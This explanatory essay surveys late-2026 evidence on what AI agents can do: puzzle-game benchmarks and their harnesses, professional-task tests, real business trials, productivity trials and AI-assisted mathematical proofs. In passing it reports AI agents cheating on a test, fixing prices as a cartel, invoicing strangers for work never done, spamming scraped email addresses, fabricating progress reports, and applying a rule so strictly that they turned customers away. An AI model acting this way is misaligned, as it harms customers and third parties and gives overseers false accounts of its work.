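- One had to do all this and also replay every recorded move through the program until it reproduced each 64-by-64 screen exactly.

The requirements affected the score less than the model did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% with GPT-5.4 to 73% with GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting. Within any one setting, the best and worst versions were 5 to 14 points apart. On its own, the requirement to write a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. The version with exact replay always scored highest, but it used roughly two to three times as much computation as the version with only a written description.

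Rodionov then tried GPT-5.6 Sol. At its maximum reasoning setting, the version with a written description completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Exact replay raised its score only from 96% to 99%, which means that a model this strong no longer needed instructions to build and check a simulator. Code may still have helped, since all four versions could run Python at any time.

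The experiment covers only public games, which are easier than the foundation's private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games did, so its training data may have included them. To prevent cheating, Rodionov ran the agents in a sealed environment with no web search and no mention of the test's name. In an earlier set-up, one agent had obtained information it was not supposed to have, and another had apparently started a second copy of a game to practise on.

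### Whether success through a harness counts

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the foundation's harness and 96% as a coding agent in Rodionov's harness. The scores are only loosely comparable because the games differed, but the gap is too large for the different games to explain all of it.

The foundation keeps custom harnesses off its main leaderboard because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built the software around it. In an experiment with Duke University, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game with the same harness. Much of the solution to the first game must have been in the harness.

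OpenAI used different settings in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarising old material when the context window fills up. The standard harness discards that reasoning after each action and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the resulting score as 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI calls the gain a tripling, so its comparison may use a different set of games from the official score.

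François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided the developer reports the settings and the cost. This distinction seems right. Nobody would test a person's ability to learn a game by erasing their reasoning after every move. Letting an agent keep its reasoning gives it no information about the rules of any game, so the results still reflect the system's own ability.

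The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model selects what is worth writing down, and Fable 5.2's lead suggests that the model does this better than its rivals. But the complete system matters more for judging what agents can do at work, because that is what people use. Coding skill can also improve the system's memory. Faisal reports that in the winning research paper of the 2026 contest, a model had a full record of what it had seen and done, and could search that record with code.

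These results show that agents can learn outside software. But the games have the same features that make software easy for agents, and few jobs have them. The player soon sees the effect of each action, can tell when a level is complete, and can restart the level after a mistake.

### Professional tasks and freelance projects

Two tests have people judge AI models' work on tasks from real jobs. *GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. For each task, experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported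 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including animations, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

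So within about a month of each other, one test suggested that AI was close to matching professionals and the other that it could do almost none of their work. The results differ partly because the tasks end in different kinds of product. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can write directly or produce with a script. Many freelance projects end in video, sound or three-dimensional models, which an agent has to look at or listen to in order to judge their quality.

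The length of the work and the standard for success also differ. GDPval tasks take professionals about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects take about 29. A GDPval grader compares two pieces of work, so a flawed answer can still win or tie. A client is likely to reject a good animation with one scene missing, and longer projects have more parts that can go wrong.

In GDPval, the model also receives exact instructions on what to produce and the material to work from. When OpenAI removed some of this context from the instructions, GPT-5 did worse. Neither test includes much of the work that surrounds a project, such as finding out what the client wants or revising after complaints. The freelance result is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but the differences in design between the tests still explain why a high GDPval score doesn't mean that a company can hand over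 whole jobs.

### Physics, persuasion and robots

Theoretical physics is far from programming, but many of its calculations have one correct answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 well-defined research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. In October, the model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. As in research mathematics, this is expert work with a precise definition of success. The test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a calculation worth doing.

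Persuasion fits the argument about checking less well, since no program can verify that a message is convincing. Yet in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Models might be good at this without automatic scoring because their training text contains an enormous amount of argument, preference tuning rewards answers that people like, and the other person's replies provide feedback within minutes. Whatever the explanation, "coding tool" is a poor description of a system that raises more money than professional fundraisers.

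AI models have also become better at controlling robots. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's November 2026 results on RoboDojo, a simulation in which the model uses camera images to control a two-armed robot. Fable 5.2 did better than other leading models with the same harness, and better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says the gains extend to robot tasks it never explicitly trained the model on. Practising with a simulated robot is still much easier than practising with a real one in an unfamiliar kitchen.

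### Shops, cafés and new companies

Running a business combines all the difficulties that these tests separate. The work is long, the instructions are vague, other people have their own interests, and the effects of a bad decision may not show up for weeks. In a July review of the evidence about AGI, Wiblin (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. He thinks the best attempts to measure this gap are rather odd experiments with vending machines, a café, a shop, and an "AI Village" in which agents organise live events.

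Agents do better in simulated businesses than in real ones. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, managing stock and prices, paying daily fees and dealing with dishonest suppliers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 across five runs. In a version with competitors, it organised a price-fixing cartel and steered rivals to expensive suppliers. Two months earlier, Claude agents had run a real kiosk in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

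Better procedures can help agents outside software. HackerNoon's *We Let an AI Run a Business* describes Anthropic's trials of an AI-run shop in its office. The first agent lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, newer models did much better, helped by checklists and by tools for looking up stock and costs before quoting a price. An AI manager helped less, cutting discounts by 80% but tripling refunds. The checklists did part of what tests do for a coding agent, by making the shop agent check its decisions against the facts before acting on them.

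In Stockholm, a Gemini-based agent called Mona has run a café since April 2026, instructing human baristas through Slack messages. According to Futurism's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It was much worse at daily ordering. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days it failed to order bread. It had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on opening costs, and early sales came to $5,700. Andon Labs, which runs the experiment, thinks the agent loses track of old orders once they drop out of its context window.

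Faulty memories can be as harmful as missing ones. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a company where agents held nearly every job. One agent reported that the app's performance on phones had risen 40%, though nobody had worked on it. When an agent made something up, the claim went into its saved memory, and the agent later recalled it as fact. The founder estimated that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up.

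In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* reported on seven models. Each received $300, a computer and 72 hours, and was told to "make as much money as possible". None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers voided the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and sent them spam. Most of the agents were idle more than half the time, and Meta's Muse paused for more than 40 hours in a row.

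The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, uses stronger models and stricter rules. Three models each started five businesses, and all 15 lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a website and email, and the rules banned unsolicited sales messages. The businesses opened on 30 November.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
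|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Fable found things people would buy, mainly energy-code reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, but spent more on advertising than it earned. It made a sale on 1.7% of clicks, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The losses exclude the cost of running the models.

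Three days is very little time to make a profit, and many human founders would also have lost money, though the trial included none for comparison. The result is therefore better evidence of the agents' judgement than of their ability to make a profit. The agents could easily build a shop and take payments, but Fable didn't recover its advertising costs, and Astra kept its losses small mainly by avoiding business.

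### An uneven profile

Researchers call a profile like this jagged because a system can be far above human level on one task and below it on another that people find easier. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto wondered in July how a model that could work on open mathematical problems scored only 7.8% on games that most people learn quickly. Ethan Mollick, a management professor whom thezvi quotes, called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November.

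Some of agents' weaknesses have shrunk within months. Todd noted in early 2026 that leading models couldn't finish a Pokémon game that children can beat, but by July GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed*. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 81% in less than nine months. Both are games, which a model can practise easily and a program can score. Agents have improved much more slowly at running businesses since the tungsten cubes episode. This supports the view that training improves agents fastest where success is easy to score, although persuasion is a clear exception.

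The table lists the newest result in each domain, roughly in order of how quickly somebody can tell whether the work is right.

| Domain | Result | How people or software check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzle games | 81.2% with the standard harness, 100% with a provider's settings (December 2026) | The game shows at once when a level is complete |
| Theoretical physics calculations | 49 of 50 correct (October 2026) | Comparison with a known answer |
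| Using desktop software | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (September 2026) | Often by inspecting the resulting files and settings |
| Persuasion | Better than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers (June 2026) | People's opinions or donations after a conversation |
| Simulated company | Above 80% on easy tasks, broken constraints on the hardest (April 2026, with 2025 models) | Software rejects invalid entries but accepts poor decisions |
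| Professional tasks (GDPval) | Matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons (March 2026) | Expert judgement of a finished document |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 2.5% acceptable (October 2025) | Judgement of a whole project from a client's point of view |
| Starting a real business | All 15 businesses lost money (December 2026) | Sales and costs over weeks or months |

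## Trials and self-reports of people working with AI

In most of the tests so far, AI systems worked alone, but most people who use coding agents give them instructions, read the result and correct it. These users care how much faster or better they work with an agent than without one, and many programmers believe that this difference changed abruptly in late 2025.

### Programmers' accounts of late 2025

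Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. On 4 January, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, called the two models an inflection point. He thought they were only incrementally better than earlier models, but that this was enough to make many much harder coding problems solvable.

Willison has since collected similar accounts from others. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Max Woolf, who had been a sceptic, gave agents jobs that he thought would take him months, and reported that they kept doing them correctly. Paul Ford, who used to run a software services firm, cleaned up a large data set for a friend and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the job.

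In *November Inflection* (2026), the software engineer Martin Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. Tornhill still ships software, but agents write it under his direction. Fowler thinks the Christmas break reinforced the shift to agents, because people who were normally too busy had a couple of weeks to try the new models. The shift may therefore seem sudden partly because of when people tried the agents, as well as when the agents improved.

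*On the usefulness of AI agents*, published on erikjohannes.no by a researcher who studies agents, is more sceptical. In autumn 2025 the researcher found that agents wrote too much code and quickly made whole projects unmanageable. By spring 2026 they were good enough for prototypes and small projects if told to wait for approval before changing more than 100 lines. An agent also produced a complete research paper, which was coherent but not very interesting. The researcher has no use for agents outside work and thinks most people overestimate their usefulness.

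These accounts agree that agents improved, and some come from people who had expected to be disappointed. They are much weaker evidence of how much time agents save, because people with a striking experience are more likely to write about it, and nobody who finishes a task with an agent can observe how long it would have taken without one.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

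Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether the developer could use AI for that task. Fixing the list first meant that nobody could appear more productive by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Developers could choose any AI tool or none, and they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues then estimated

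effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, the effect was +19% after an adjustment for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. The table compares this with what people believed, and with the results of a second trial that METR began in August 2025.

| Estimate | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
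|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | |
| Measured, first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured, second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured, second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they believed it had taken 80. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating in general, and the error was specific to what AI contributed.

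Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it, reviewing its output and being idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to the code it wrote. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew more about. Becker and colleagues consider these possible explanations for the slowdown only suggestive, because 246 tasks are too few to test each one.

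Developers also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take when they were allowed to use AI. A company that measured productivity by lines of code would have recorded a gain, even though the tools were slowing its developers down.

The 19% figure is out of date. It was measured with tools that are now well over a year old and on people whom AI was unusually unlikely to help, and even then the true slowdown could have been as small as 2%. Becker and colleagues wrote that their results were compatible with large savings on new projects or unfamiliar code. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the believed and measured effects is harder to dismiss, because people still judge the newer agents in the same way.

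### The second trial and developers who wouldn't work without AI

The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported the time savings of 18% and 4% shown in the table. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from them. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

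Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI reduces to two hours. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. METR notes that only a minority of tasks and developers seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but a few tasks like this one could greatly change the result.

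Another problem was that one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to report how long the first task had taken. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound, and that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

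Press reports overstated developers' reluctance. The Next Web wrote that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to participate, but METR did collect a large data set. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

The reluctance is good evidence that many developers expect AI to save them time or effort. It doesn't show that they are right about the time, since the developers in the first trial expected the same and still believed it after working more slowly. But their misjudgement was far too small to turn two hours into 20, so some of the savings on the missing tasks are probably real. Some developers in the first trial also said that AI made the work less tiring, which is a sensible reason to prefer it even at the same speed. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting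 used to Uber.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported that AI made their work three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that hardly matter. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand, and gain very little from it.

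Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

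The same pattern appears in the wider literature on coding assistants. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that effects are more often positive in studies that ask for people's perceptions than in those that use objective measures or statistical tests. They counted 187 indicators of productivity, and a typical study uses five of them, so an average of the results would mean little.

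### Speed, quality and experience in other trials

Other trials of software work have found clear gains, though often with older tools. In a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, freelance programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI. The server had to pass a set of visible tests, and programs like it are common in training data. A much larger trial by Cui and colleagues covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), AI raised output by 26% on average, but senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. The result for senior developers fits METR's first trial better than the overall gains of 56% and 26% do. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that such studies tested tools that complete code or answer questions, rather than agents.

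Newer evidence comes from Microsoft, which offered its engineers the command-line agents Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of these engineers between January and April 2026. They estimate that engineers who adopted an agent merged about 24% more code changes than they would have otherwise, and they saw no sign of the effect fading over the four months. But engineers chose whether to use the agents, and the busiest were more likely to start and to continue. The researchers tried to correct for such differences, but doing so is less reliable than assigning agents at random. A merged change may also be large or trivial. The researchers add that some field experiments that did assign AI at random found no significant change in merged work, while others found a significant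 increase.

Code written faster with AI could also be harder for the next developer to work on. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports an experiment on this with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI, and those with AI took about 31% less time at the median. Other participants then extended the resulting programs without AI. Whether AI had helped write the code made no consistent difference to them. The application was small, so problems that build up over years would not have appeared.

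People who code with AI may understand their own programs less well. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own programs, a large effect. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot, the agent group lost most of its advantage.

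With the agent, novices submitted first versions as accurate as those of the better programmers, but they understood their code less well. A teacher or employer who looked only at the finished program could not have told the two groups apart. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. With a stronger model, programmers might rarely have to extend the code without help, but understanding it would still matter for checking the agent's work.

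Trials of how AI affects learning give mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Shen and Tamkin, in which professional software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the more able ones may simply have asked better questions.

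In customer service, too, AI has tended to help beginners most. One well-known study found an average productivity gain of 14% to 15%, and 34% for novices. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in which the best workers answered faster with AI, but their service got worse by both customers' ratings and an objective measure. One explanation is that the AI spreads the habits of good workers, which helps beginners but does little for people who already have those habits.

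### Novices in a biology laboratory

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that simulate how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Such models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge.

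Only four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not have detected even a fairly large effect. Based on its confidence interval, people with AI could have been anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as people without it.

The partial results are more favourable to AI. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through most procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models explained procedures well but often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups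 rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Later models may make fewer such mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of late 2026.

Unlike METR's developers, the participants who had the models became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Perhaps a dead cell culture is hard to overlook, whereas a developer who ends up with working code can easily overlook the time spent correcting it.

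### Older tools and work that nobody would have done

Trials take so long that people have usually stopped using the tools tested by the time the results are published. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (May 2026) reports an August 2024 trial with 647 customer-service workers at Alibaba. METR's second trial began three months before Opus 4.5 came out. The trials and the programmers' accounts therefore mostly concern different agents, so a disappointing trial from 2025 does not refute what Karpathy or Tornhill said about 2026.

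A trial of this kind also measures how much AI helps a person, not what the AI can do alone. Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a required change by themselves, though usually without the documentation and tests the project required. Yet developers with access to the same model were slower, because prompting and checking took more time than the AI saved. Conversely, a person and an agent may do well together only because the person catches the agent's mistakes.

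Finally, a trial that fixes its tasks beforehand leaves out work that people take on only because they have an agent. In one of the accounts Willison collected, Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, spent a few days using Claude Code to build a lighting-design application for an audience of three people. He could never have justified writing it by hand. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), 44 engineers described work they had done in the past month only because an agent existed, and 36% of them had been working in code or technologies they didn't know. Of the 67 answers to a question about what had lost respondents time, about half mentioned wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned the effort of checking it.

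This extra work is hard to value. Ford's $350,000 is what a client would once have paid for a similar conversion, but his friend would presumably not have paid it, so the benefit was smaller. Similarly, Epoch AI treats its estimates of how long engineers' work would have taken without AI only as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

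Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains on individual tasks shrink by the time software is released, which they attribute to steps that still depend on people. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise. An application like Ashworth's counts as a new app but adds almost nothing to total usage.

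## Mathematical proofs and large programs produced by AI

Trials and surveys measure what AI does for typical users, but much of the argument for a break from earlier technology rests on single achievements, such as a proof of a theorem that people had failed to prove for generations. Reports of these achievements are like case reports in medicine. A report of one patient's recovery shows that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens, because doctors may not have written up the patients who died. A report of an AI achievement is most useful when it records who set the goal, what the AI did, what people contributed and how the result was checked.

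### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, falling from 25% of the numbers up to 100 to 7.8% of those up to a million. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this pattern to a function of complex numbers, the zeta function. He proposed that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. If this proposal, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the error in a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x can grow only slightly faster than the square root of x. For the 78,498 primes up to a million, the estimate is about 130 too high, and the hypothesis implies that it can't be wrong by more than 550.

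Anthropic's models had worked on the problem before the successful attempt. In August 2026 the company reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. The model couldn't prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic says it found a new result along the way. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, it tried 650 ideas that failed before coordinating about 60 subagents, which are copies of the model with separate tasks.

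According to Anthropic's record of one such session, which lasted 54 hours, the coordinating model required each subagent to check its argument for mistakes by testing it on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false. An argument that also "proves" the hypothesis for that function must contain an error.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, led the successful attempt. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the start of serious work to 6 October and the breakthrough to 15 November. In Alpöge's account, quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he had prepared for the problem since his student days. He wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote,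 "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge warned that his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

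On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A draft in ordinary mathematical prose had passed 250,000 pages, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*, so nobody could check it by reading. The next day the people who develop and use Lean certified the proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for their confidence:

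- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved in the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the export. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

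Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the core of Lean is a small conventional program that applies fixed logical rules, so the check is not one AI model judging another's work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which means the code contains no hidden assumption of the result. The code proves both the original Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

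The length of the code is a poor measure of the depth of the mathematics. In another project, Anthropic had Claude translate the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of the Riemann proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original Riemann proof's length. Rubinstein ran the shorter version through six checkers, and all accepted it.

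People still can't explain the proof. Rubinstein's guide to it, a 265-page working draft written with several AI models, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further statements, but proves none of them outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

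In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further and claim that an argument counts as a proof only if it gives people insight. By their definition, the Riemann hypothesis remains unproved. But their objection is about what mathematicians should value and doesn't make the theorem any less true.

It is less clear whether people could have done this without AI. Brian Conrey, an expert on the hypothesis, told AFP he doubted that any human had come close to this proof (NTV, *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu*, 2026). But on the day Alpöge announced his result, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete 900-page proof that takes an entirely different route. He had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers it credible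 and without major gaps. If Masullo's proof holds up, the clearest advantage of working with Claude was speed.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is reversible near every point, so nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that such a map must also be reversible as a whole.

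The mathematician Akhil Mathew raised the question, and on 20 July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions that Claude Fable had found. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map is reversible near every point. But it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map as a whole has no inverse. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, u is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map with Isabelle, a proof checker unrelated to Lean. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

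A day after the announcement, Terence Tao explained on his blog why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. Any of the three factors of the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for example, could have been the linear one. Different pairs of polynomials can therefore give the same product, so the map can't be reversed as a whole.

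Now suppose we know that the linear factor was t − 1, and the cubic changes very slightly. Its roots move only slightly, so the root still close to 1 must belong to the linear factor. The multiplication is therefore locally reversible, as long as the two polynomials never share a root. Tao imposes an equation that keeps their roots apart and fixes the scale of the two factors.

The linear and quadratic polynomials have five coefficients in total, but the counterexample needs three dimensions. Tao's equation removes one dimension and fixing one coefficient of the cubic removes another, leaving a curved three-dimensional shape within five-dimensional space. Surprisingly, polynomial changes of variable turn this shape into ordinary three-dimensional space. In the new coordinates, multiplication becomes Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes. Tao confirms this step by calculation but has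 no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

Some mathematicians were less impressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, who said the result was "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect from AI, because machines can check far more polynomials than people can. But Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find it. For maps of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 non-constant terms, which must all vanish, and the three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to try. Fable must have narrowed the search enormously, although we can't tell from the formula whether Fable used the structure Tao describes.

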